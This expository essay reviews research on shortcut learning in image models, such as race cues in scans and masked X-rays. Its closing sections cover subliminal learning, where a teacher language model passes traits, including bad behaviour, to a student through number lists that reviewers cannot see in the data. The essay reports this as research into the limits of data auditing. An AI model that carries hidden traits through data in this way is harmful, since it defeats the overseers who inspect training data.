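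*RadDiff* (2026) tried to describe the difference by searching for phrases that fitted one racial group's X-rays better than another's. Two of the phrases it associated with Asian patients were "small right apical pneumothorax" and "no focal consolidation or pneumothorax". The first describes a partly collapsed lung and the second rules one out, so neither helps much in recognising race. Both also concern the presence or absence of disease, which predicted race poorly in the earlier study.

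Heart scans provide a more precise account of where the information is. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex. All the images came from one scanner, so differences between machines could not be the cue. A network trained to tell the two groups apart had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

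| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Outlines of the heart chambers only | 74.2% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

Cropping removed almost nine-tenths of the network's advantage over guessing, while blurring the heart removed only a tenth. The network therefore relied mostly on information outside the heart. Grad-CAM maps peaked on the heart in only 6% of the test images. They peaked on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and on imaging artefacts in another 50%. Some of these artefacts are faint copies of the skin and fat layers, which appear when the magnetic field interacts with the body.

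The cropping experiment can't separate fat from artefacts, because it removes both. The percentages describe where the maps peaked, not how much each region contributed to the accuracy. The cropped images may also contain more information than the 55.4% result suggests, because they include the shape of the heart, and outlines alone were enough for 74.2%. Perhaps the outlines also showed where the heart lay in the frame, or the network had too few images to learn the shape from the cropped versions.

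If body fat is the main cue in these scans, the cue may be visible to doctors, who can see fat under the skin but have no reason to compare it between racial groups. Body fat might also help models recognize race in chest X-rays, since body mass index is a poor guide to how fat is distributed, but the heart study did not test this.

Networks recognise race better in some kinds of scan than in others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably recognising other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

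### Beer, beans and knees

A network can also appear to detect traits that a scan could not plausibly record. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a standard network on knee X-rays from a large arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, using the patients' answers to dietary surveys as labels. Its AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

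The researchers then tested what else a network could learn to recognise in the same X-rays. According to ZME Science, it identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. It could also identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year of the scan. The site may be recognisable from where staff placed labels or blacked out patients' details.

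Recognising the site helps only if patients at different sites have different diets. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reported large differences between the sites in patients' demographics and outcomes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are two sites with 100 patients each, and that 63 patients avoid beans at the first and 37 at the second. A network that recognised only the site would have an AUC of 0.63. Real differences in diet between sites are probably smaller than that, so the network may have combined several cues.

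Some of these cues are real anatomy rather than artefacts. Men's and women's knees differ, so if men in the study drank more beer than women, a network could use anatomical differences between the sexes to predict beer drinking. This would not show that drinking beer changes the knee.

Hill and colleagues tried to remove the cues they knew about, such as differences between sites and manufacturers. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts "only marginally successful". Hill said that if researchers blocked one cue, the network would pick up another that it had ignored. The accounts of the study don't give the scores after correction, so it is hard to tell how much of the original 0.73 depended on site or equipment.

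It is also uncertain which cues the original network used. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) reported that the network relied on race, gender, location and the scanner. The researchers were more careful, writing that a network's ability to learn these variables "merely establishes potential" and does not mean that it uses them when trained for another task.

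### Reading race out of a diagnosis model

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activations. The new layer's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the group. This shows that the network encoded race, meaning that another program could recover it from the activations. It does not establish their conclusion that such networks were likely to use cues related to race in their decisions.

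Networks can encode race even when they could not have used it as a shortcut during training. Lee and colleagues trained models to outline the chambers of the heart, some only on White volunteers and others only on Black volunteers. Race could not predict anything within each training set because it never varied. Yet a simple classifier given any of these models' activations could tell Black and White volunteers apart about 95% of the time. Similarly, Sutariya and Petersen report that *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* found that networks trained to diagnose disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

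How strongly a network encodes race also depends on its training. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, kept one image per patient and randomly altered the training images. Race was recoverable from their diagnosis network with an AUC of just 0.64. They also used far fewer images and compared four groups instead of three, so it isn't clear how much of the difference from 0.86 came from these precautions.

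Cropping the X-rays to the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 on outside data, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068. Masking everything outside the lungs reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but left the difference between groups almost unchanged at 0.079. So weakening the encoding of race did not reliably make diagnostic performance more equal.

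An intervention test would settle whether a network relies on race, but it requires changing only the racial cue in an X-ray, and researchers don't know what that cue is. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (June 2026) instead tried removing information about race from the models' activations. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and six existing image models, without retraining them. Four of the models had learned from everyday images, one from biomedical images and one from a different collection of chest X-rays.

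For each characteristic, such as race or heart failure, they calculated the part of the activations that a straight-line formula could predict from it and subtracted that part. They then trained a new classifier for each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and compared it with one trained on the original activations:

dependence = diagnostic AUC before removal − diagnostic AUC after removal

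| Characteristic | AUC for recovering it from the activations | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recover than race, but removing it reduced diagnostic accuracy about twelve times as much. The best predictor of how much the models depended on a characteristic was the strength of its association with the finding in the hospital's records, which explained about half of the variation. How strongly the models encoded the characteristic explained very little more.

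The results suggest that race contributes little to these diagnoses, but the method could underestimate its role. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, and the new classifier could compensate by using other features correlated with race. The original classifier may therefore have relied on the removed part even if performance dropped only slightly. The subtraction also left a lot of information about race in place, since a more flexible program could still recover it with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five characteristics with a method that also removes more complex patterns, and race and sex still mattered least. Hospitals often retrain the whole network for their own use, but this study did not examine whether the result holds after retraining.

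Accuracy differed between racial groups. Across nine models, the AUCs for the best and worst of four groups differed by an average of 0.069 per finding. In the six models used for the removal experiment, removing race reduced the difference only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) increased it to 0.079. No group did consistently much worse, since all four had average AUCs between 0.752 and 0.767. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how often each group had each finding and partly to chance variation in the smaller groups.

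Other evidence suggests that some networks do use demographic shortcuts. *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, a 2024 MIT article that Everyday AI republished, reports that the diagnosis models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in performance between groups. Using race, sex or age as a shortcut would produce this pattern, but so could some other property of a model or its training data that increased both the accuracy and the gaps. Brown and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly their networks encoded age, which gives better evidence than comparing models that may differ in other ways.

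A hospital that records race can compare a model's errors across racial groups, even if nobody knows what cue in the images might explain the differences. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits. An audit could reveal that a model misclassified all Black patients, which radiologists might not notice because they can't recognise race in the images. Unequal errors alone don't establish that the model relies on race.

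### Alarms when there is no shortcut

Automatic detectors can make encoding look more alarming than it is. *SHORTKIT-ML* collects more than 20 methods for auditing a model's activations. To check for false alarms, its developers tested 12 detectors on artificial activations with no difference between two groups of patients. Three of the detectors reported a shortcut every time, so an auditor who used only one of those three would learn nothing from an alarm.

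The developers' remedy is to require at least seven of the 12 detectors to raise an alarm, which eliminated the false alarms but also makes weak shortcuts easy to miss. When the groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations in the affected activations, only five detectors raised an alarm, probably including the three that always do. Four others never responded to any artificial shortcut, however strong, because they need information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. On that data, the rule therefore required alarms from seven of the eight detectors that could respond.

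A smaller share of detectors raised an alarm for race in real chest X-rays once the developers excluded three unreliable ones. On MIMIC-CXR, the count fell from five of 13 to two of ten in each of the four networks tested. On CheXpert, it fell from six or seven of 13 to three or four of ten. Within each network, exactly the same detectors responded to age as to race. The developers think this is because each detector's output is only yes or no, which hides differences in strength.

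Even a correct alarm would not show that a diagnosis depends on race, because *SHORTKIT-ML* defines a shortcut as information about a group that remains in the model's activations after accounting for the diagnosis. The heart models trained on volunteers of a single race could also trigger an alarm under that definition.

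## Images a model can classify after the evidence is removed

The studies of race in medical scans never tested whether radiologists could learn to recognise race, so they don't show how much a network can detect that a doctor cannot. A human informativeness test directly compares people and networks. For example, researchers can black out the lungs in a chest X-ray and have both classify what remains.

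### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran such a test on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They looked at five conditions: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, pneumonia, air around the lung (pneumothorax) and partial collapse of the lung (atelectasis). Using lung outlines that another program had drawn, they made five versions of the collection and trained separate networks on each:

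- the whole image
- the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the lungs blacked out with a rectangular box
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the contents of the box

The box removes more of the evidence than an outline does. An outline leaves the shape of the lungs visible, as well as the heart between them.

When the researchers trained and tested networks on the same version of the X-rays, the AUC for fluid ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, including for networks that had never seen a lung. With the lungs boxed out, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using information in the margins beyond those three facts.

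Some of the information the models used may be medical. Fluid collects between the lungs and the chest wall, so part of it can remain visible outside the lung outline. The box hides more, but its size still shows how tall and wide the lungs were, and illness can change both. Using the same size box for every patient would have removed that clue.

The networks trained on whole images are more worrying because they are the kind a hospital would use. For all five conditions, they did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on lungs cut out along their outline. On the cut-out lungs, they were near or below chance for fluid, pneumonia and atelectasis. They improved when the researchers widened the cut-out to include the surrounding area. This suggests that they used something near the lungs. However, they may have failed partly because lungs on a black background are unlike anything in their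 training data.

### One reader and thirty images

A radiology resident with five years' experience then examined 75 of the test images, three for each combination of condition and version. The 30 images with the lungs removed included 35 cases of the five conditions, since one patient can have several, and the resident found two. Both were in images where the lungs had been cut out along their outline rather than boxed out, and one was an enlarged heart, which that method leaves visible.

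One reader's score of two out of 35 is low, but it can't represent radiologists in general. Even if the 35 cases were independent, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. He also found whole images difficult, often because nobody had told him which direction the X-ray came from.

The comparison with the networks is also uneven. They were trained on tens of thousands of labelled X-rays without lungs, while the resident had ten practice images. AUC depends only on how the patients are ranked, so a network gets credit even when it scores a patient with fluid only slightly higher than one without. A careful doctor who sees no lungs will usually report nothing, so he gets no credit for a faint suspicion. A fairer test would show him two lungless X-rays, one from a patient with fluid, and ask him which patient had it. A network with an AUC of 0.85 would be right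 85% of the time on this test.

### Pacemakers and borders

Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to find out what the networks were using. This attribution method covers different combinations of image patches and measures how the output changes. In some X-rays, it highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. It also highlighted the heart itself, so the network was combining the shortcut with the proper evidence. Anyone who sees the highlighted X-ray can identify the pacemaker and understand why the shortcut works, since many people with heart disease have pacemakers, although a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart.

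In X-rays without lungs, SHAP also highlighted areas at the edge of the image, far from the heart, for no reason the researchers could see. They add that noise from a particular scanner might be spread across the whole image, like the traces of resizing in web images, and that SHAP could not single out such noise.

An unexplained difference in image borders may still have an ordinary cause. In their study of Covid X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each collection and found that the borders differed in brightness, which would not have been obvious from any single X-ray. The difference probably came from how staff had positioned the patients or processed the images.

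Masking can also miss a shortcut that lies inside the region doctors care about. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks had an AUC of 0.58 with the disc blacked out along its outline, 0.44 with it boxed out and 0.78 with only the disc visible. These scores could come from networks that use the right evidence or from networks that use the size of the disc. Doctors compare the disc with the cup inside it, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one group of patients and not the other, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0, so these networks were evidently sensitive to size.

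### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

If a network depends on a quirk of one hospital's images, it should fail elsewhere. Sourget and colleagues tested this on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an American collection. These are the average AUCs:

| Networks trained on | Fluid | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Atelectasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs boxed out | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
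| Only the contents of the box | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Whole image | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The networks trained on X-rays with the lungs boxed out fell almost to chance on the American X-rays, as the researchers had expected. However, the American X-rays were whole images, so these networks were facing both a new hospital and their first images of lungs. Networks trained on whole images also did badly, scoring 0.56 and 0.59 for two of the conditions. These results are good evidence that none of the networks transferred well, but weaker evidence that the margins contained only local quirks. Boxing out the lungs in the American X-rays too would have been a better test of that.

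A good score at another hospital would not have ruled out that the networks relied on spurious features, either. DeGrave and colleagues trained Covid detectors on 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in publications and other web sources, and on negative ones from a single American hospital. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. To check whether a difference in labels could explain the drop, the researchers counted outside patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, but the drop remained.

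Shortcuts also produced some of the performance that survived. The patient's shoulders tended to reach the top of the frame in positive X-rays and sit slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the odds of Covid predicted by the model rose about 700-fold, far more than when they pasted random patches there. The outside collection had the same difference in shoulder position, so this cue kept working. The researchers also showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in X-rays from a new hospital. If more men than women had Covid in both places, a detector could use sex as a cue in both.

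DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance reflected genuine signs of Covid. They did not measure how much of the surviving half came from position, so "minority" is an inference, though a reasonable one. An outside test can expose a shared shortcut only if it includes patients for whom the cue and the disease don't go together. Researchers can assemble such a group for shoulder position, but not for a border effect that nobody can describe.

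### Classifying a picture from fifty pixels

Sourget and colleagues chose what to remove from medical knowledge. Carter and colleagues let the network decide. Their pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds, and they searched each one for a "sufficient input subset", a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the network confident:

1. Start with the whole picture and the class the network assigns to it.
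2. Try covering each remaining pixel with a neutral colour, and remove the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Put them back in reverse order until confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

On average, the networks needed less than 5% of a picture to classify it with 99% confidence. For the comparison with people, the researchers kept the 5% of pixels that the search had removed last, about 51 of 1,024.

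| | Whole pictures | Chosen 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

The four participants beat the 10% expected by chance, perhaps because a few blue pixels suggest a ship, a bird or an aeroplane. But the search chose pixels for their usefulness to a network. If it had kept the 51 pixels most useful to a person, the participants would probably have done better and the networks worse.

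People can make sense of some of the sets. The researchers also ran a faster version of the search on larger photographs from ImageNet, where the sets included bamboo for a giant panda and the edge of the plate for a pizza. Others consisted of patches of sky for traffic lights.

Carter and colleagues argue that the CIFAR-10 pixels contain real statistical signal and don't just expose an overconfident network. They trained new networks on only the chosen pixels, and these correctly classified 92% to 95% of test pictures reduced in the same way. But the search had also chosen the pixels in the test pictures, and its choices can reveal the original network's prediction. A result in the supplement suggests that they did: a ResNet20 correctly classifies 92.5% of whole pictures, but a ResNet20 trained and tested on pixels chosen using a ResNet18 reached 94.9%. Removing 95% of a picture shouldn't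 improve accuracy unless the choice of pixels carries information about the prediction of the more accurate ResNet18.

The random pixels avoid this problem, because no network selected them. New networks trained on a random 5% of each picture's pixels were right 50% to 54% of the time, five times the chance rate. So a small random set of pixels carries a lot of information, though less than the main result implies.

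Networks can also classify images better than chance from small patches of background. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes a comparison of several object collections in which researchers gave networks only a small, seemingly blank area from each picture. The networks beat chance on every collection, and by a wider margin when the photographs came from a controlled, studio-like setting than when they came from the web.

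### What a reduced image reveals about a whole one

A network that can classify an image from 51 of its 1,024 pixels may not depend on those pixels when it has the whole image. When Carter and colleagues used their faster search, which favoured the edges of the pictures, they found different sets of pixels in the same collection that were also enough for the network. A set can therefore be sufficient without being what the network normally uses.

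Pixel sets selected using one network also work poorly for others. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the pictures reduced to the pixels selected using it, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of those reduced pictures.

Training a new network on reduced images tests only whether the remaining pixels are informative, which is even further from the original question. Networks trained on the chosen pixels correctly classified only 21% to 42% of whole images, and Carter and colleagues warn that these networks may not use the same features as networks trained on whole images.

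A better way to study a finished model is to give it a nearly complete image and change one part. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with models that answer questions about X-rays. They asked whether a named finding was present, then blacked out either the region where a radiologist had marked the finding or a region of the same size elsewhere. In a larger set of questions, they swapped the X-ray for another patient's. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

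| Model | Marked region hidden | Similar region elsewhere hidden | Swapped, opposite answer | Swapped, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. The other three models did use the image, since they changed their answers more often when the new X-ray had a different correct answer. But most of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers hid a marked region, partly because some X-rays had several marked regions and only one was hidden. Among X-rays with a single marked region, hiding it still changed only 37.6% of correct answers for Gemma, 35.3% for MedGemma and 13.3% for Qwen.

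These unchanged answers don't prove that the models used a shortcut on the original X-rays. A model may have used the marked region when it was visible and relied on something else, such as a tendency to answer yes, when it was hidden. The answers that changed are more informative because they show that hiding the region affected the model's output.

### Whether an unreadable cue is a spurious one

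A model may be right to use a cue that people can't use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence for this. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

Their definitions use two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and treat a feature as any number *f* that one can calculate from an image *x*:

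usefulness = average of *y* × *f*(*x*), where *y* is the label

Suppose that *f* is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An adversary then makes a tiny change to each image. The feature is robust if it stays useful whatever the adversary does. If the adversary can give it the wrong sign in every image, its usefulness falls to −1, which makes it useful on the original images but non-robust. A dog's ears are robust, while a faint pattern in the pixels may not be.

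To test whether networks can learn from such patterns alone, the researchers altered training pictures so that an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled the pictures to match its mistakes. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered ones.

| Labels on the training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, a subset of ImageNet |
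|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. A fixed rule might relabel every dog as a cat. A network that learned from the visible animals would then wrongly call every dog in the test a cat. The network could classify the test pictures correctly only by using the faint patterns the alterations added, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

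One argument for treating features that people can't see as genuine signal is that they predict the label in new pictures. Training gives a network no reason to prefer ears to any other equally predictive feature. On this view, people miss these features because human perception is limited. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares them to the colours in a bird's plumage that other birds can see and most humans can't. Those colours are real and may affect whom the bird mates with. Buckner also suggests that networks may predict how proteins fold by using patterns too complex for people to grasp. Forbidding networks to use cues that people can't understand would rule out the discoveries that make such networks valuable.

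The opposing argument is that a feature can predict well without being genuine. Ilyas and colleagues took their test pictures from the same collections as their training pictures, and a hospital tag would also predict well under those conditions. Buckner himself gives the example of lens flare, which reliably shows where the light is in a photograph but comes from the lens, not the scene. He calls such things artefacts, to distinguish them from both signal and random noise. Faint patterns could also be artefacts of cameras or image compression. Whatever its source, a feature is dangerous to rely on if an invisible change can reverse it.

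Both descriptions probably fit some of the patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful patterns from those that respond to artefacts in the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive features and only exploit blind spots in one network, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. A person looking at the altered pictures would see no difference between these types.

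Buckner proposes two ways to tell signal from artefact, but neither is decisive for a classifier. The first is to check whether many different methods find the same feature. This can expose a quirk of one network but not a quirk of the data, since any good method would find the hospital tag. The second is to check whether changing the feature in the world changes what it predicts. The tag fails this test because removing it doesn't cure the patient, but a rash also fails, even though it is a good sign of measles. Buckner accepts that this requirement may be too strict, and argues that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose of the investigation.

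A large gap between a model's score and people's therefore shows only that the model can use something that these people, with this display and this much practice, could not. It's worth testing such a model on images from other sources, because doctors won't notice when a cue they can't see stops working. But how well people score doesn't show whether a cue is legitimate, since people can also learn to use spurious cues, such as the association between pacemakers and enlarged hearts. People can call the blank patches of background spurious because they know the patches contain no part of the object, not because the patches look blank.

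The same holds when there is no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large test of reading chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers could not list every pattern in the wording that the model used, and they argue that manual inspection can't find them all. But the model's success plainly shows that the test is flawed, because the test is meant to measure how well a model reads X-rays and this model never saw one.

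## Number lists that pass on a trait no reader can see

The radiology test questions contained patterns that predicted the right answers, though nobody could list all the patterns. Training data can also change a model through a signal that doesn't predict any answer. Cloud, Le and colleagues described such a signal in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls. They did this in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies. Cloud and colleagues kept 10,000 of the remaining replies and used them to train a student, a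 fresh copy of the same original model. The student never saw the system prompt or the word "owl".

The model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also passed on preferences through computer code, and a teacher model trained to behave badly passed on some of its bad behaviour through numbers and written-out reasoning. The effect was less consistent in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, where only some animal preferences transferred.

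Vo and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with that model, using teachers trained on 90 examples that named owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers about animals, and the students mentioned them in 55.6%. The researchers then had each student generate the numbers used to train the next one. After ten rounds, the rate was still 21.1%.

### How this differs from a shortcut

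Unlike the X-rays with hospital tags, the number lists have no diagnosis or other label for a cue to predict. The student's task is to predict the teacher's next number, which it does well by copying the teacher. Any pattern in the numbers gives information about the teacher's preference, which the student does not have to predict.

An intervention test on the student's input would not work either, because a question about its favourite animal contains no numbers, and so no cue to add or remove. Researchers have to change the training data instead, for example by using lists from a teacher with no special preference. The experiment is therefore evidence about the limits of inspecting data, not about how models use shortcuts.

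### Looking for a trace

Cloud and colleagues read the lists and found nothing that pointed to the trait. They also asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt instead of training it on them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither the outside judges nor the model with the examples in its prompt could identify the trait.

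Having people read the lists is the weakest of these checks, because people who haven't practised on labelled lists can't know what an owl teacher's numbers look like. The prompt test may also have failed because it used too little data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, so each list probably contains very little of the signal.

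Some data of this kind contains signs of the trait that readers can find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. A filter and a language model remove answers that hint at the preference, but student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. Later investigations found subtle traces that people and language models could often identify by reading the data, though number lists contain much less for a reader to interpret.

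### Why the signal depends on the model

In the original experiments, the trait transferred only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small step to imitate the teacher on any input, that step moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

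A model with only two weights shows how this works. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. The "trait" is a higher answer to the input (1, 2), and one training step has changed the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.2. The student then takes one step to match the teacher on a different input:

change in weights = (teacher's answer − student's answer) × input

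| Input used for training | Teacher's answer | Student's new weights | Student's new answer to (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The student never trains on (1, 2), but its answer to that input rises in two cases and falls in none. In the second row, a negative answer from the teacher strengthens the student's trait. Someone who saw only that answer would have no reason to connect it with the trait, because the connection is in the weights.

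The guarantee fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. If the student's first weight were 0.5, matching the teacher on (1, 0) would lower its output on (1, 2) from 0.5 to 0.1. Most of the difference between the two models would then come from their starting weights, not from the trait.

The theorem doesn't cover the hundreds of steps in a real training run. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that it also shows only whether transfer can happen, not how much. Still, a larger example works similarly. Madl trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits well above chance.

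*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific mechanism in language models. The teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they used the vector in place of the system prompt, the trait transferred. The vector makes the model favour an animal and, as a side effect, changes which numbers the model chooses. A student can reproduce those changes by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference.

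The side effect seems to come from arbitrary connections inside the model. Hadley and Gultepe considered whether it might instead come from meaningful ones, such as a model that favors cats writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken meaningful connections. But when they added the same noise to the teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. They don't claim that noise explains the whole effect.

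A trait can pass between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, paired small models that differed in specific ways. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured the increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
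|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was therefore real but usually tiny.

Long and Paulo used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026). They generated uniformly random numbers and estimated how much training on each one would push a particular model towards naming the elephant. They then trained the model on the lists, but excluded from the training calculation the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest the other way. The model's rate of naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%, while excluding numbers chosen at random had almost no effect. The most effective numbers differed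 between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with different random seeds, so a number has no fixed meaning like "elephant" that a reader could learn.

### Finding the numbers that matter

Researchers have still located part of the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that particular numbers and animals are linked inside a model, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) gives two of their pairs, 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred when students trained only on numbers without such links.

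Schrodi and colleagues instead pointed to divergence tokens. A token is a unit of text, such as a number or part of one, and a divergence token is one where teachers with different preferences would continue the same list differently. About 10% of the tokens were divergence tokens in the data used in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026). Leaving them out of training largely prevents transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found a concentrated signal, with five tokens accounting on average for 67% of the total difference that an owl prompt made to the probabilities in a list.

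An inspector needs several teachers with different preferences to find divergence tokens, and someone who has only received a dataset won't have them. Weckbecker and colleagues tried influence methods, which don't need the other teachers. For one model and a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest had the same effect as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for elephants, and its success varied between models. The inspector also has to name the animal before ranking the tokens, so the trait must already be known. Even if the ranking were accurate, the highlighted numbers would look ordinary.

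How often each number appears may also matter, in addition to the order. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect, which suggests that order was important. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the teacher's overall frequencies. These lists still preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. For the Pythia models, an inspector who also had lists from the unchanged model might therefore be able to tell from a chart of the frequencies that something had changed the teacher, but the chart would not show which animal was involved.

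### When the trait appears

Some follow-ups suggested that the effect was fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the changes can take. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT and 12.9% with an empty prompt.

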